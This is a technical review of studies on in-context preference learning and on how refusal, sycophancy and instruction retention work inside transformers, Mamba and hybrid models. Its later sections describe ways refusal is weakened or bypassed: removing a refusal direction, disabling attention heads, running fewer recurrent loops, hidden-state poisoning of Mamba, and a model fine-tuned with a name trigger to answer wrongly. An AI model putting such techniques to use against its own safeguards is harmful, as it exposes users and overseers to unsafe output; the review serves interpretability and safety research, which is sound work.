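They argue that alignment is harder than regression partly because its loss is non-convex, so gradient descent could get stuck at a poor solution. With their choice of reward, however, the factor $e^{-\|Wx\|^2}$ cancels from every fraction in the Plackett-Luce formula, leaving a convex loss. The task still differs from regression because the model has to compare rewards.

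### Ablations of small transformers

To find out which parts matter in practice, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 design from scratch. The standard model had 20 layers, 3 heads and a width of 96. Each task had 20 responses, each a vector of five numbers that mixed the right answer with a random one:

$$y_i = r_i\, W^{*}x + (1-r_i)\, W_i^{-}x,$$

with a new random matrix $W_i^{-}$ for every response and a reward $r_i$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Training used only the ranking of the responses. The test score was the squared error relative to the right answer, averaged over 256 new tasks.

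The model's error fell as the prompt grew. With about 14 responses, it was slightly lower than the error of 50 steps of gradient descent on the Plackett-Luce loss. The construction would need more than 600 blocks to run 50 steps, so the 20-layer model wasn't simply implementing it.

A model with linear attention could hardly solve the task. A model with one attention head did much worse than a model with three, but using four or six brought no clear gain over three. The model without feed-forward layers failed to learn from the ratings. A 5-layer model did much worse than the standard model, and improvement levelled off after 15 layers.

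Wang, Wu and colleagues describe softmax attention and feed-forward layers as necessary, and they point out that three heads matches their proof exactly. The depth matches less closely, since 15 layers is fewer than the 19 blocks the proof would use for a single step.

### Whether these parts are necessary

The proof shows that one combination of parts is sufficient. It gives no lower bound, so another combination might need fewer layers or no softmax. The ablations test necessity within one design, after 1,500 training steps at the only learning rate the paper lists. Every head had 32 dimensions, so the one-head model was also narrower than the three-head model. Removing the feed-forward layers also removed their parameters, the same confound as in language modelling, and no control compensated for the missing parameters.

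The failure of linear attention is especially hard to interpret, because the responses in this experiment allow a solution without any ranking. The random parts average out over many responses, and $r_i^2$ has an average of 1/3, so

$$\frac{3}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i$$

is an unbiased estimate of the right answer. It is a linear attention formula, with the rewards as keys and the responses as values. With 20 responses its expected squared error is about 5.5 percent of the error from always answering zero. Copying the response with the highest reward, which a single softmax head can do, would reduce this to about 0.9 percent. Softmax is therefore useful here, but linear attention could in principle have done quite well. Its failure probably came from training.

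Using softmax in this way doesn't require a key-value cache either. In the construction for two responses, neither head's scores depend on which token is attending. The first head computes

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{\gamma r_i}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{\gamma r_i}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the large number that multiplies the rewards. A recurrent model could keep the two sums in a state of fixed size and update them after each response. The second head's average has the same form, because all the responses share one query and $W$ is in the weights. The model would still need nonlinear functions for the exponentials and the division, which feed-forward layers can approximate.

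*State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) includes a proof about SSMs combined with feed-forward layers, which uses a repeated selection that closely resembles the one in the alignment proof. To select the next most important token, each step takes a softmax-weighted average that leaves out the tokens already selected, and a feed-forward network approximates the division in that average.

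The argument about running sums applies to ratings of responses to one query. If the prompt contains rated responses to many queries, the model first has to find the ones for the current query. This is a form of recall, so the limits on a fixed-size state apply again. Wang, Wu and colleagues didn't train an SSM or hybrid model on either version of the task, so their experiments can't show whether such a model would need attention.

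### The accuracy of the critic

Following preferences given in the prompt depends on the rewards as much as on the architecture. When Wang, Wu and colleagues replaced a growing share of the rewards with random numbers, the error of both the small transformers and gradient descent rose considerably.

They then tested self-correction in two chat models that were current in 2024, Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Each model answered each question, checked its answer for bias and answered again.

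The second answers were more accurate in most categories of bias. One exception was physical appearance, where Llama 2 got slightly worse. For Vicuna, the improvement was larger in categories where it judged its own first answers more accurately. The same method cut the success rate of one type of attack on Vicuna's refusals from 95 to 1 percent.

In a more controlled test, they replaced Vicuna's criticism with a correct verdict on its first answer, and then made some of the verdicts wrong. Final accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of wrong verdicts. Correct verdicts probably help partly by elimination, since each question has three options and a model told that its first choice was wrong has only two left.

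Correct verdicts helped for up to three rounds, but when the model relied on its own criticism, performance began to decline after about one. A Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters couldn't correct itself even with correct verdicts. Wang, Wu and colleagues link this failure to the depth their theory requires, but small models differ from large ones in many other ways. The researchers didn't remove any parts of the language models, so these tests support their claim about critics but not their claims about softmax or feed-forward layers.

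Later work also found that poor criticism limits self-correction. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) summarises evidence that language models have more trouble detecting their errors than correcting them. But accurate feedback may not be enough. *Corrective In-Context Learning* (2025) found that performance got worse when the prompt included explicit corrections of a model's answers. It also cites Monea and colleagues (2024), who found that language models struggle to improve when the only feedback in the prompt is whether earlier answers were right or wrong.

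### Learning one person's preferences from comparisons

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a different form of preference learning. The prompt contains one person's choices between pairs of responses, and the model has to predict that person's next choice. Each response has a list of features, and the vector $\theta$ records how much the person values each feature. If $\phi$ is the difference between the features of two responses, the person prefers the first with probability

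$$\sigma(\phi\cdot\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\phi\cdot\theta}} .$$

They prove that a single layer of linear attention can predict the wrong probabilities for some people, however many choices the prompt contains. The layer averages $z\phi$ over the examples, where $z$ is $1$ if the person chose the first response and $-1$ otherwise. It then applies a fixed linear map. The average approaches

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\tfrac12\,\phi\cdot\theta)\,\phi\big],$$

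which is not a linear function of $\theta$, so no single linear map can recover every $\theta$.

For example, suppose there is only one feature and $\phi$ is always $1$ or $-1$. The average is then $\tanh(\theta/2)$. If the layer multiplies this average by 2.16, the correct factor for $\theta = 1$, then for someone with $\theta = 4$ the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.89 instead of the true 0.98. With several features, the distortion can also make the model give the wrong response the higher probability.

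Sun, Xu and Wei's proof covers only one linear layer, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that comparisons alone can't support this kind of adaptation even in more expressive transformers. In the example, the nonlinear function $\theta = 2\,\mathrm{artanh}(\mu)$ recovers the preference exactly. Exact recovery is also possible with several features as long as they vary in every direction, because $\mu(\theta)$ is then the gradient of a strictly convex function and no two values of $\theta$ produce the same average. A feed-forward layer after the attention could approximate the inverse of $\mu(\theta)$. Linear attention therefore needs a nonlinear part here, as it does for nonlinear regression.

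They add the time a person took to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. They prove that, with response times, the model can adapt correctly to people unlike those in training. In experiments on synthetic and human decisions, it also adapted better to such people.

### Learning from rewards and actions

In-context reinforcement learning is a related problem in which the prompt records what an agent did and what happened, and the model has to choose actions or estimate how good a situation is. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, prove that softmax attention can carry out a standard algorithm for the second task, temporal-difference learning. The value $v(s)$ of a state $s$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Each layer improves the estimate:

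$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \sum_{k} K_k(s)\,\big[R_k + \gamma\, v_l(S_k) - v_l(S_{k-1})\big].$$

The bracket compares the old estimate for a state with the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The weights $K_k(s)$ come from softmax attention and are larger for states similar to $s$.

The estimates become more accurate with depth if, in the long run, each state puts more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its attention weight on earlier visits to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is more than 95 percent.

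Softmax is sufficient for this algorithm but not necessary, since earlier work such as *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear attention. The number of heads is also flexible. Xie and colleagues first use two heads per layer, then show that a single head followed by a fixed shift of one position computes exactly the same thing. The number of heads in one construction is therefore a poor guide to how many a model needs.

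Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, combine reinforcement learning with preferences. Their transformers never receive a reward, and the prompt instead contains comparisons, either between two actions in the same state or between two whole sequences of actions. One method still requires the best actions as training targets, while the others learn from comparisons alone. In navigation, continuous control and choosing between options, the models adapted to new tasks about as well as models trained with full rewards. These experiments show that transformers can learn from comparisons in the prompt, but they don't include other architectures.

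Researchers have also applied state-space models (SSMs) to in-context reinforcement learning, which relies on rewards rather than preferences. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses Mamba, an SSM, to learn from the recorded progress of other learning agents, and argues that Mamba's speed on long sequences suits it to many such problems.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several networks for identifying a new task from an agent's recent experience. A plain MLP that processed each step separately and averaged the results did about as well as a transformer in most environments. Weighting the average by attention didn't noticeably help, and it hurt performance in two environments. A recurrent network generally did worse than the MLP. The paper argues that a single step can be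 enough to identify the task. If so, selecting particular examples matters little in this setting, and the result may not carry over to prompts where only a few examples are relevant.

The closest controlled comparison of attention and SSMs is still the reward-prediction experiment by Arda and colleagues. It suggests that an SSM can learn from rewards without softmax attention if its state is large enough for the number of keys. But the models only had to predict the reward of a given option, not produce a better response from a set of rated ones.

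### Preferences stated in long conversations

Chatbot users usually mention what they like rather than give numerical ratings, and they expect the model to take it into account later. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, a benchmark that measures whether models do this. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where a generic answer would probably recommend it. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions, with each preference in three forms: the user states it outright, reveals it by accepting or rejecting suggestions, or mentions it in passing during a longer exchange.

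Zhao and colleagues placed up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. Another language model judged whether each answer followed the preference without being unhelpful. A manual check of 200 judgments found errors in 5 percent. For most models, accuracy was below 10 percent after 10 turns of unrelated conversation.

They also tried adding a sentence before the answer to remind the model to consider the user's preferences. The table gives accuracy on questions about restaurants for three leading models of the time.

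| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder doesn't repeat the preference, so a model that improves with it must already have been able to retrieve the preference. So most of Gemini's failures after 10 turns were failures to use the preference without the reminder. After 300 turns the reminder no longer helped, which suggests that Gemini also had trouble retrieving the preference. o1-preview could still retrieve it after 300 turns but rarely did so without the reminder.

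Training can change this behaviour a great deal without changing the architecture. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 80 percent of the topics, and it then did better on the remaining topics than with any of the prompting methods. Its attention to the part of the prompt containing the preference also increased, by up to 5 percent. Zhao and colleagues did not intervene on attention, so this doesn't show that the increase caused the improvement.

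Later benchmarks test harder forms of the problem. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on preferences that users state directly, mention in context, show through their style or express as feedback on an experience. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that change over time. In one case, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion starts to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive. The conversations mention the new job but don't have to state the new preference.

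HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month conversation history of about 163,000 tokens. Each question offers five responses. Where a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses usually fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 percent of the time, and ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Scores were low partly because Li, Paranjape and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

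All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong options. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so searching through a long history was not their main difficulty. But adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. In other experiments, attention's clearest advantage is exact retrieval, which would not by itself solve this problem.

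None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of architecture. All three compare released models with different training, and Mistral's improvement after fine-tuning shows how much training can matter. The models named in PrefEval also include no SSM or hybrid. Matched models exist, such as the Olmo project's billion-parameter transformer, hybrid and Gated DeltaNet models, but none of these studies tests them on preferences.

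## Refusal and other safety behaviour across architectures

Developers also train preferences into a model's weights, so the model follows them without examples or ratings in the prompt. One result of this training is that models refuse harmful requests. Researchers have asked which parts of a trained model refusal depends on, and whether refusal changes when recurrent layers replace attention. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. A transformer's refusals could depend mostly on its feed-forward layers, for example, while a model without such layers could learn to refuse just as well.

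### Copying safety-trained weights into another model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of transformers. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received a particular round of safety training. The researchers copied either the safety-trained model's attention weights or its feed-forward weights into the other model and counted how many harmful requests the combined model refused. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. The other was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-tuned version of it.

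Each test used 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. The table shows how many of the 30 requests the combined models refused, based on a manual check of every answer.

| Source of the weights | Benchmark | Attention weights copied | Feed-forward weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
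| RealSafe-R1-7B | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| Safety-tuned Llama | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Safety-tuned Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Safety-tuned Llama | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

Feed-forward weights restored more refusals than attention weights did in all six comparisons, but they could also make the model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). The combined model refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests with RealSafe's feed-forward weights and none with RealSafe's attention weights. The Llama pair showed no over-refusal on TwinPrompt, but it was tested on only five harmless requests.

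These samples are small, so Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the RealSafe pair with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals of harmful requests and 33 of harmless ones, while the attention weights produced 8 and 2. The researchers had again selected requests on which the two original models behaved differently, so the 33 percent figure does not estimate how often the combined model would refuse ordinary harmless requests.

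Attention may still matter for refusal. At least 31 of the 100 harmful requests got no refusal from either combined model. Refusing some of these requests probably depends on both trained attention weights and trained feed-forward weights, although randomness in sampling could explain a few of these cases. Feed-forward layers also hold most of a transformer's parameters, so copying them transfers many more trained weights than copying attention does, and the study doesn't control for this difference.

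Zong and colleagues also copied feed-forward weights four layers at a time. In the RealSafe pair, layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect, with 13 refusals out of 100. When they added the groups one after another, refusals reached 64 with six of the seven groups and fell to 61 with all seven. A difference of three is too small to show that the last group reduces refusals, especially since they chose the order of the groups using the same requests. The smaller tests had similar dips, so the effects of the groups are not simply additive.

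### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

The transplants show which weights can restore refusal, but not what those weights do. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) separates recognising that a request is harmful from making a refusal more likely. It compares 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that has gone through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse.

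To measure recognition, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads vectors inside a model, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It read what each attention or feed-forward layer added to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they converted the stream $h$ into scores $z$ for possible next tokens, as the model does at its last layer, and compared tokens typical of refusing with tokens typical of complying:

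$$R(h) = \log \sum_{r\,\in\,\text{refusing}} e^{z_r(h)} \;-\; \log \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{complying}} e^{z_c(h)} .$$

The amount of refusal that a layer writes is the change in $R$ when the layer adds its output. Suppose the refusing tokens have a total probability of 0.2 and the complying tokens 0.4. Then $R = \ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If a feed-forward layer changes the totals to 0.6 and 0.2, $R$ rises to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so the layer has written about 1.79. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average amount written for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, so as not to count refusal that a layer adds equally to every request.

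In all 36 models, the probe detected harmful requests better from attention outputs than from feed-forward outputs, with the largest difference in the early layers. In all 18 post-trained models, feed-forward layers contributed more to the refusal signal than attention did. Post-training increased the feed-forward contribution in every pair of base and post-trained models, but it did not consistently make harm easier to detect. The base models could already separate most harmful requests from harmless ones, and post-training mainly made them act on the difference.

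Feed-forward writing also moved towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23 percent of it in the base models and 64 percent after post-training. Some of this shift may come from the inputs, because only the post-trained models received requests in a chat format. When six pairs received identical inputs, the overall increase in writing remained, but its distribution over the layers varied between models.

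To test whether the two steps are connected, Weng and colleagues gave a model a harmless request and replaced some of its attention outputs with those from a matched harmful request. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the number of refusals from 11 to 39 out of 100. They then repeated the swap but restored the original feed-forward outputs in certain later layers, and refusals fell to 14. In Gemma4-12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58 with the swap and fell to 16 when the feed-forward outputs were restored.

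In a separate test on three models, restoring the feed-forward outputs removed 27 to 83 percent of the shift in $R$. Restoring the attention outputs in the same later layers removed at most 19 percent of the shift, and increased it in two of the models. This is good evidence that information from attention affects refusal partly through later feed-forward layers. The exact layers matter less, since restoring randomly chosen later feed-forward layers also removed 30 to 84 percent of the shift.

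The pathway was much weaker in Qwen3.5-9B. Swapping its attention outputs left the number of refusals at 29, and restoring its feed-forward outputs removed only 11 to 19 percent of the small shift in $R$. Qwen3.5 is a mostly recurrent hybrid, while the other models in this experiment are transformers. That could explain the difference, but testing one hybrid, whose training also differed, isn't enough to establish it.

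Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, found a similar split between recognition and refusal in models that apply one block of layers several times. With fewer repetitions, the models refused much less often, although a probe could still detect that a request was harmful.

### Attention heads that weaken refusal

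An earlier study of reasoning models seems to give attention a larger role. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's last layer whether the model would refuse, and applied the probe at every token while the model reasoned about a harmful request. In models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-trained models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

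A small set of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, contributed to the drop. Yin and colleagues measured how each head's output affected the probe's prediction at that point and disabled the heads that lowered it most. Disabling about 3 percent of the heads reduced the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers to below 10 percent. In two of the models, that share had started at 19 to 38 percent, depending on the benchmark. Both tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the altered models also refused more harmless ones.

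This doesn't contradict the transplant study, because the two methods test different things. A transplant shows which trained weights can add refusals to a model that lacks them, while disabling a head shows whether that head suppresses refusal. A head can suppress refusal whether or not safety training changed its weights.

The studies also have two models in common. One is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which received RealSafe's weights and is among the models in which Yin and colleagues found the sudden drop. If RealSafe's training had worked mainly by correcting the heads that suppress refusal, its attention weights should have restored most of the refusals, but they restored only 8 of 100. The training may have strengthened the feed-forward layers enough to outweigh those heads, or it may have changed the information the heads receive from earlier layers. Yin and colleagues did not examine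 feed-forward layers, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

The two studies conflict more directly over timing. Yin and colleagues found signs of refusal throughout the reasoning. Weng and colleagues found little refusal writing until the answer was about to begin, when feed-forward writing jumped to a median of 16.8 across six models. The way Yin and colleagues trained their probe probably explains the conflict. They took examples of refusal from responses to harmful requests and examples of compliance from ordinary conversations, so the probe may detect a harmful topic instead of an intention to refuse. Its high score during reasoning would then mean that the model has recognised the harm, which agrees with the results of Weng and colleagues. The two teams also studied different kinds of model. The six in Weng and colleagues' timing experiment were Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and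 Yin and colleagues saw little or no drop in Qwen3.

### Steering and probing recurrent models

Everything so far concerns transformers, apart from Qwen3.5 and the models with repeated blocks. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, ran one of the earliest tests of whether methods for reading and changing a transformer's behaviour also work on recurrent models. They compared Mamba, a recurrent model, with BTLM, a transformer. Both had about 3 billion parameters and had trained on the same text collection, SlimPajama, and the team fine-tuned both on the same chat data, so the comparison is better controlled than most.

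Steering was tested in Mamba and BTLM on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy), using questions with two lettered answers. For each behaviour, the steering vector was the average difference in the residual stream between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. A multiple of this vector was added while the model answered new questions. The largest change in probability was about 0.15 in Mamba, for answers that express a wish to survive, and 0.2 in BTLM, for made-up facts. Steering had little or no effect on refusal and sycophancy in either model.

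Steering affected Mamba somewhat less than BTLM for many of the behaviours. The multiple-choice format may be partly responsible, because SSMs often have trouble connecting an answer with its letter. In a second comparison, steering changed refusal and sycophancy less in the recurrent RWKV-v5 than in Llama-2-7b-chat. Those two models had very different chat training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

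Paulo and colleagues also steered both recurrent models by changing the recurrent state directly. Changing the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than changing either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense because anything added to the stream also enters the state through later updates.

Probes carried over to Mamba more clearly. The team fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to give wrong answers when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and right answers when the name Alice appeared. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Most probes scored above 0.7 on both models. So probes could still detect information about the right answer in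 both architectures, even when the model's output was false.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that many techniques developed for transformers do not apply directly to state-space and recurrent models. This is compatible with the earlier results, because probes and steering work on the residual stream, which these recurrent models also have. A method that traces attention heads, however, needs a substitute for the attention pattern.

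### A refusal direction in Mamba and hybrid models

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) studies refusal in safety-trained models. Earlier work on transformers found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's internal vectors, roughly the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Removing this direction makes a model answer many requests it would normally refuse.

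They tested whether such a direction also works in another architecture. Two models generally use different coordinates for the same information, so a direction from one is meaningless in the other until someone aligns them. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through both models, rescaled each coordinate, and fitted a rotation

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I} \|R X_s - X_t\|_F ,$$

where matching columns of $X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the two models' vectors for the same prompt. A rotation keeps all lengths and angles, so it can't stretch one model's vectors to fit the other's.

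A probe trained to detect harm in Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 1.00 after this rotation into Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention. Falcon-Mamba's own probe also scored 1.00. When the rotation was fitted to mismatched prompts, the Llama probe's score fell to 0.33. The Llama probe also scored 1.00 in RWKV-6 and in the hybrid Zamba2-7B, compared with 0.43 and 0.52, respectively, in the mismatched controls.

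Perfect scores can hide differences between the probes, so Bosco and Srinivasan also tested the rotated probe on categories of requests that they had not used in any of the fitting. Both the rotated probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe averaged 0.95 over eight categories. In the hardest category, discrimination, the rotated probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78.

Next, they removed the transferred refusal direction from each model while it processed harmful requests, and did the same with a random direction as a control. An automatic judge classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and it agreed with two human raters in 95 percent of the cases checked. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

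| Model and layer output | Source of the direction | Nothing removed | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the transferred direction had about the same effect as removing the model's own, which raised unsafe answers to 41.5 percent. The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker because even removing a random direction produced unsafe answers to almost a third of requests. In Zamba2, nearly all the effect came from the Mamba layers, whereas retrieval depends heavily on a few attention heads. But Zamba2 has many more Mamba layers than attention layers, so the comparison doesn't show which type matters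 more per layer.

Bosco and Srinivasan's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the architectures share the same representation of refusal. They argue that a rotation has no freedom to create the match, but a rotation can turn any one direction into any other, and they fitted theirs to a set of harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal direction is the difference between those two groups, so a good fit will tend to line up the two models' directions even if the rest of their representations differ. The mismatched control doesn't exclude this, because it also mixes up which prompts are harmful. The tests on new categories are more convincing, but some categories may be hard for any model. Fitting the rotation to prompts unrelated to harm would be a stricter test.

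Without the rescaling, the transferred direction matched Falcon-Mamba's own direction poorly, and removing the transferred direction hardly changed the model's answers. The experiments show that Falcon-Mamba, like transformers, has a direction that controls much of its refusal, and that researchers can find it with help from a transformer. The transformer's direction is useful when labelled examples are scarce. With the same small number of labels from Falcon-Mamba, a detector based on Llama's direction caught 74.2 percent of harmful requests in new categories, while one built from the labels alone caught 62.8 percent. Both wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless requests.

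### Where to measure the direction

This method's success depends on where researchers measure the direction. Bosco and Srinivasan compared a direction measured in each layer's new output with one measured in the accumulated residual stream. They added each direction to strengthen refusal on prompts designed to bypass it.

Unmodified Falcon-Mamba and Mistral-7B both gave unsafe answers to 98 percent of these prompts. Adding the direction measured in the layer outputs lowered this to 6 percent in Falcon-Mamba, whether it was added to the layer output or to the residual stream. In Mistral, the rate fell to 15 percent when the direction was added to the layer output and 23 percent when it was added to the residual stream, a difference within the margin of error. Added at the same strength, the direction measured in the residual stream gave rates of 100 percent in Falcon-Mamba and 48 percent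 in Mistral. Much of this failure came from answers that broke down into repetition, which the judge often counted as unsafe.

So where a direction is measured matters much more than where it is applied, although a direction measured in the residual stream did work within a narrow range of lower strengths. The place of measurement may partly explain why Paulo and colleagues, who also measured directions in the residual stream, could hardly steer refusal. However, their models had only general chat training and may have had little refusal to strengthen.

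A part can also contain information about harm without controlling refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe detected harm from the step size, which controls the state update, with an AUROC of 0.95. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step size with a constant, the model still refused about as often (95.8 percent of the time, up from 91.7 percent). The test used only 24 answers, but it provided no evidence that refusal depends on the step size varying with the input.

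Falcon-Mamba can refuse requests without separate feed-forward layers, although the nonlinear gate in each Mamba block may serve some of the same functions. In transformers, Bosco and Srinivasan found that a refusal direction taken from feed-forward outputs was as usable as one taken from attention outputs. The large effect of feed-forward weights in the transplant study therefore reflects how those transformers learned to refuse, and doesn't imply that every architecture needs such layers.

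Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened the refusal direction only when a detector flagged a request as harmful. As a defence, this had no real advantage over returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired. Both methods reduced successful attacks to zero in the comparison on Falcon-Mamba. On a difficult set of harmless requests, the unprotected model refused 32.5 percent, the steered model 46.3 percent and the fixed rule 47.5 percent. The detector limited the performance of both methods.

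### Sycophancy and instruction retention

These comparisons have studied refusal more than other safety behaviours. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for signs of sycophancy in three transformers and Falcon-H1R-7B, a hybrid of attention and Mamba-2. The models discussed a science topic with a user who then suggested a wrong answer to a question. Duszenko kept only questions that the models could usually answer correctly without the user's suggestion.

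To find the sentences that committed a model to the wrong answer, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before a sentence and 20 from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. If including it raised accuracy by that much, it counted as an anchor for correct reasoning. Probes then had to tell the two kinds apart from the model's internal vectors. Balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds equal weight, was as follows:

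| Model | Architecture | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Transformer | 84.6% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | Hybrid | 79.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Transformer | 76.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Transformer | 73.8% |

The hybrid, Falcon-H1R, scores within the range of the three transformers, so recurrent layers don't seem to make sycophancy harder for a probe to detect. The scores measure how easy sycophancy is to detect, not how often each model gives in to the user. Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to architecture, because the transformers learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, whereas Falcon-H1R learned through reinforcement learning.

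Instruction retention, or continuing to follow rules given earlier in a conversation, depends on the prompt as well as on training. A developer may set such rules in a system prompt, and the model must then keep them available in its key-value cache or recurrent state. The limits of recurrent memory therefore matter more here than for refusal, although a few short rules need very little space. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that hostile text can disrupt the recurrent state of Mamba and some hybrids and make them lose earlier information, while the transformers tested were not affected in this way. A rule kept only in recurrent state would presumably be vulnerable too. Recall tests alone can't establish how well a model follows its instructions, because a model may remember a rule and still fail to apply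 it.

### Differences in safety training

Safety is hard to compare across architectures mainly because developers train their models differently. Bosco and Srinivasan found that Llama gave unsafe answers to 2.5 percent of plain harmful requests and Mistral to 26.5 percent, though both are transformers. Of two Mamba models, Falcon-Mamba gave unsafe answers to 10.5 percent and Falcon3-Mamba to none. Because models with the same architecture differ this much, the average for an architecture depends mostly on which models a researcher includes.

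Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code, rarely refused harmful requests, even though a probe detected them in the model with an AUROC of 1.00. Strengthening the refusal direction did not make it refuse at any strength that left its text coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to light safety training rather than to the architecture, since the same method worked on two other SSMs that had learned to refuse.

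A small amount of training can greatly change a model's refusal behaviour without changing its architecture. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 700 safety examples, chosen because they showed the largest drops in the model's predicted refusal at the end of its reasoning. The share of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 31.2 to 3.0 percent.

Rankings of released models also can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and places Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a hybrid, among the three safest, together with two GPT-OSS transformers. It attributes their safety to their ability to reason and reflect on their answers, and reports that post-training and distillation may weaken safety. The ranking shows that a hybrid can be among the safest models, but not whether the same training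 would have made a transformer safer.

Researchers could separate the two influences by giving identical safety training to models that already match in size and pretraining data. The Mamba and BTLM models of Paulo and colleagues come close, but their shared fine-tuning was for general conversation. The Olmo project's matched models would also be suitable.
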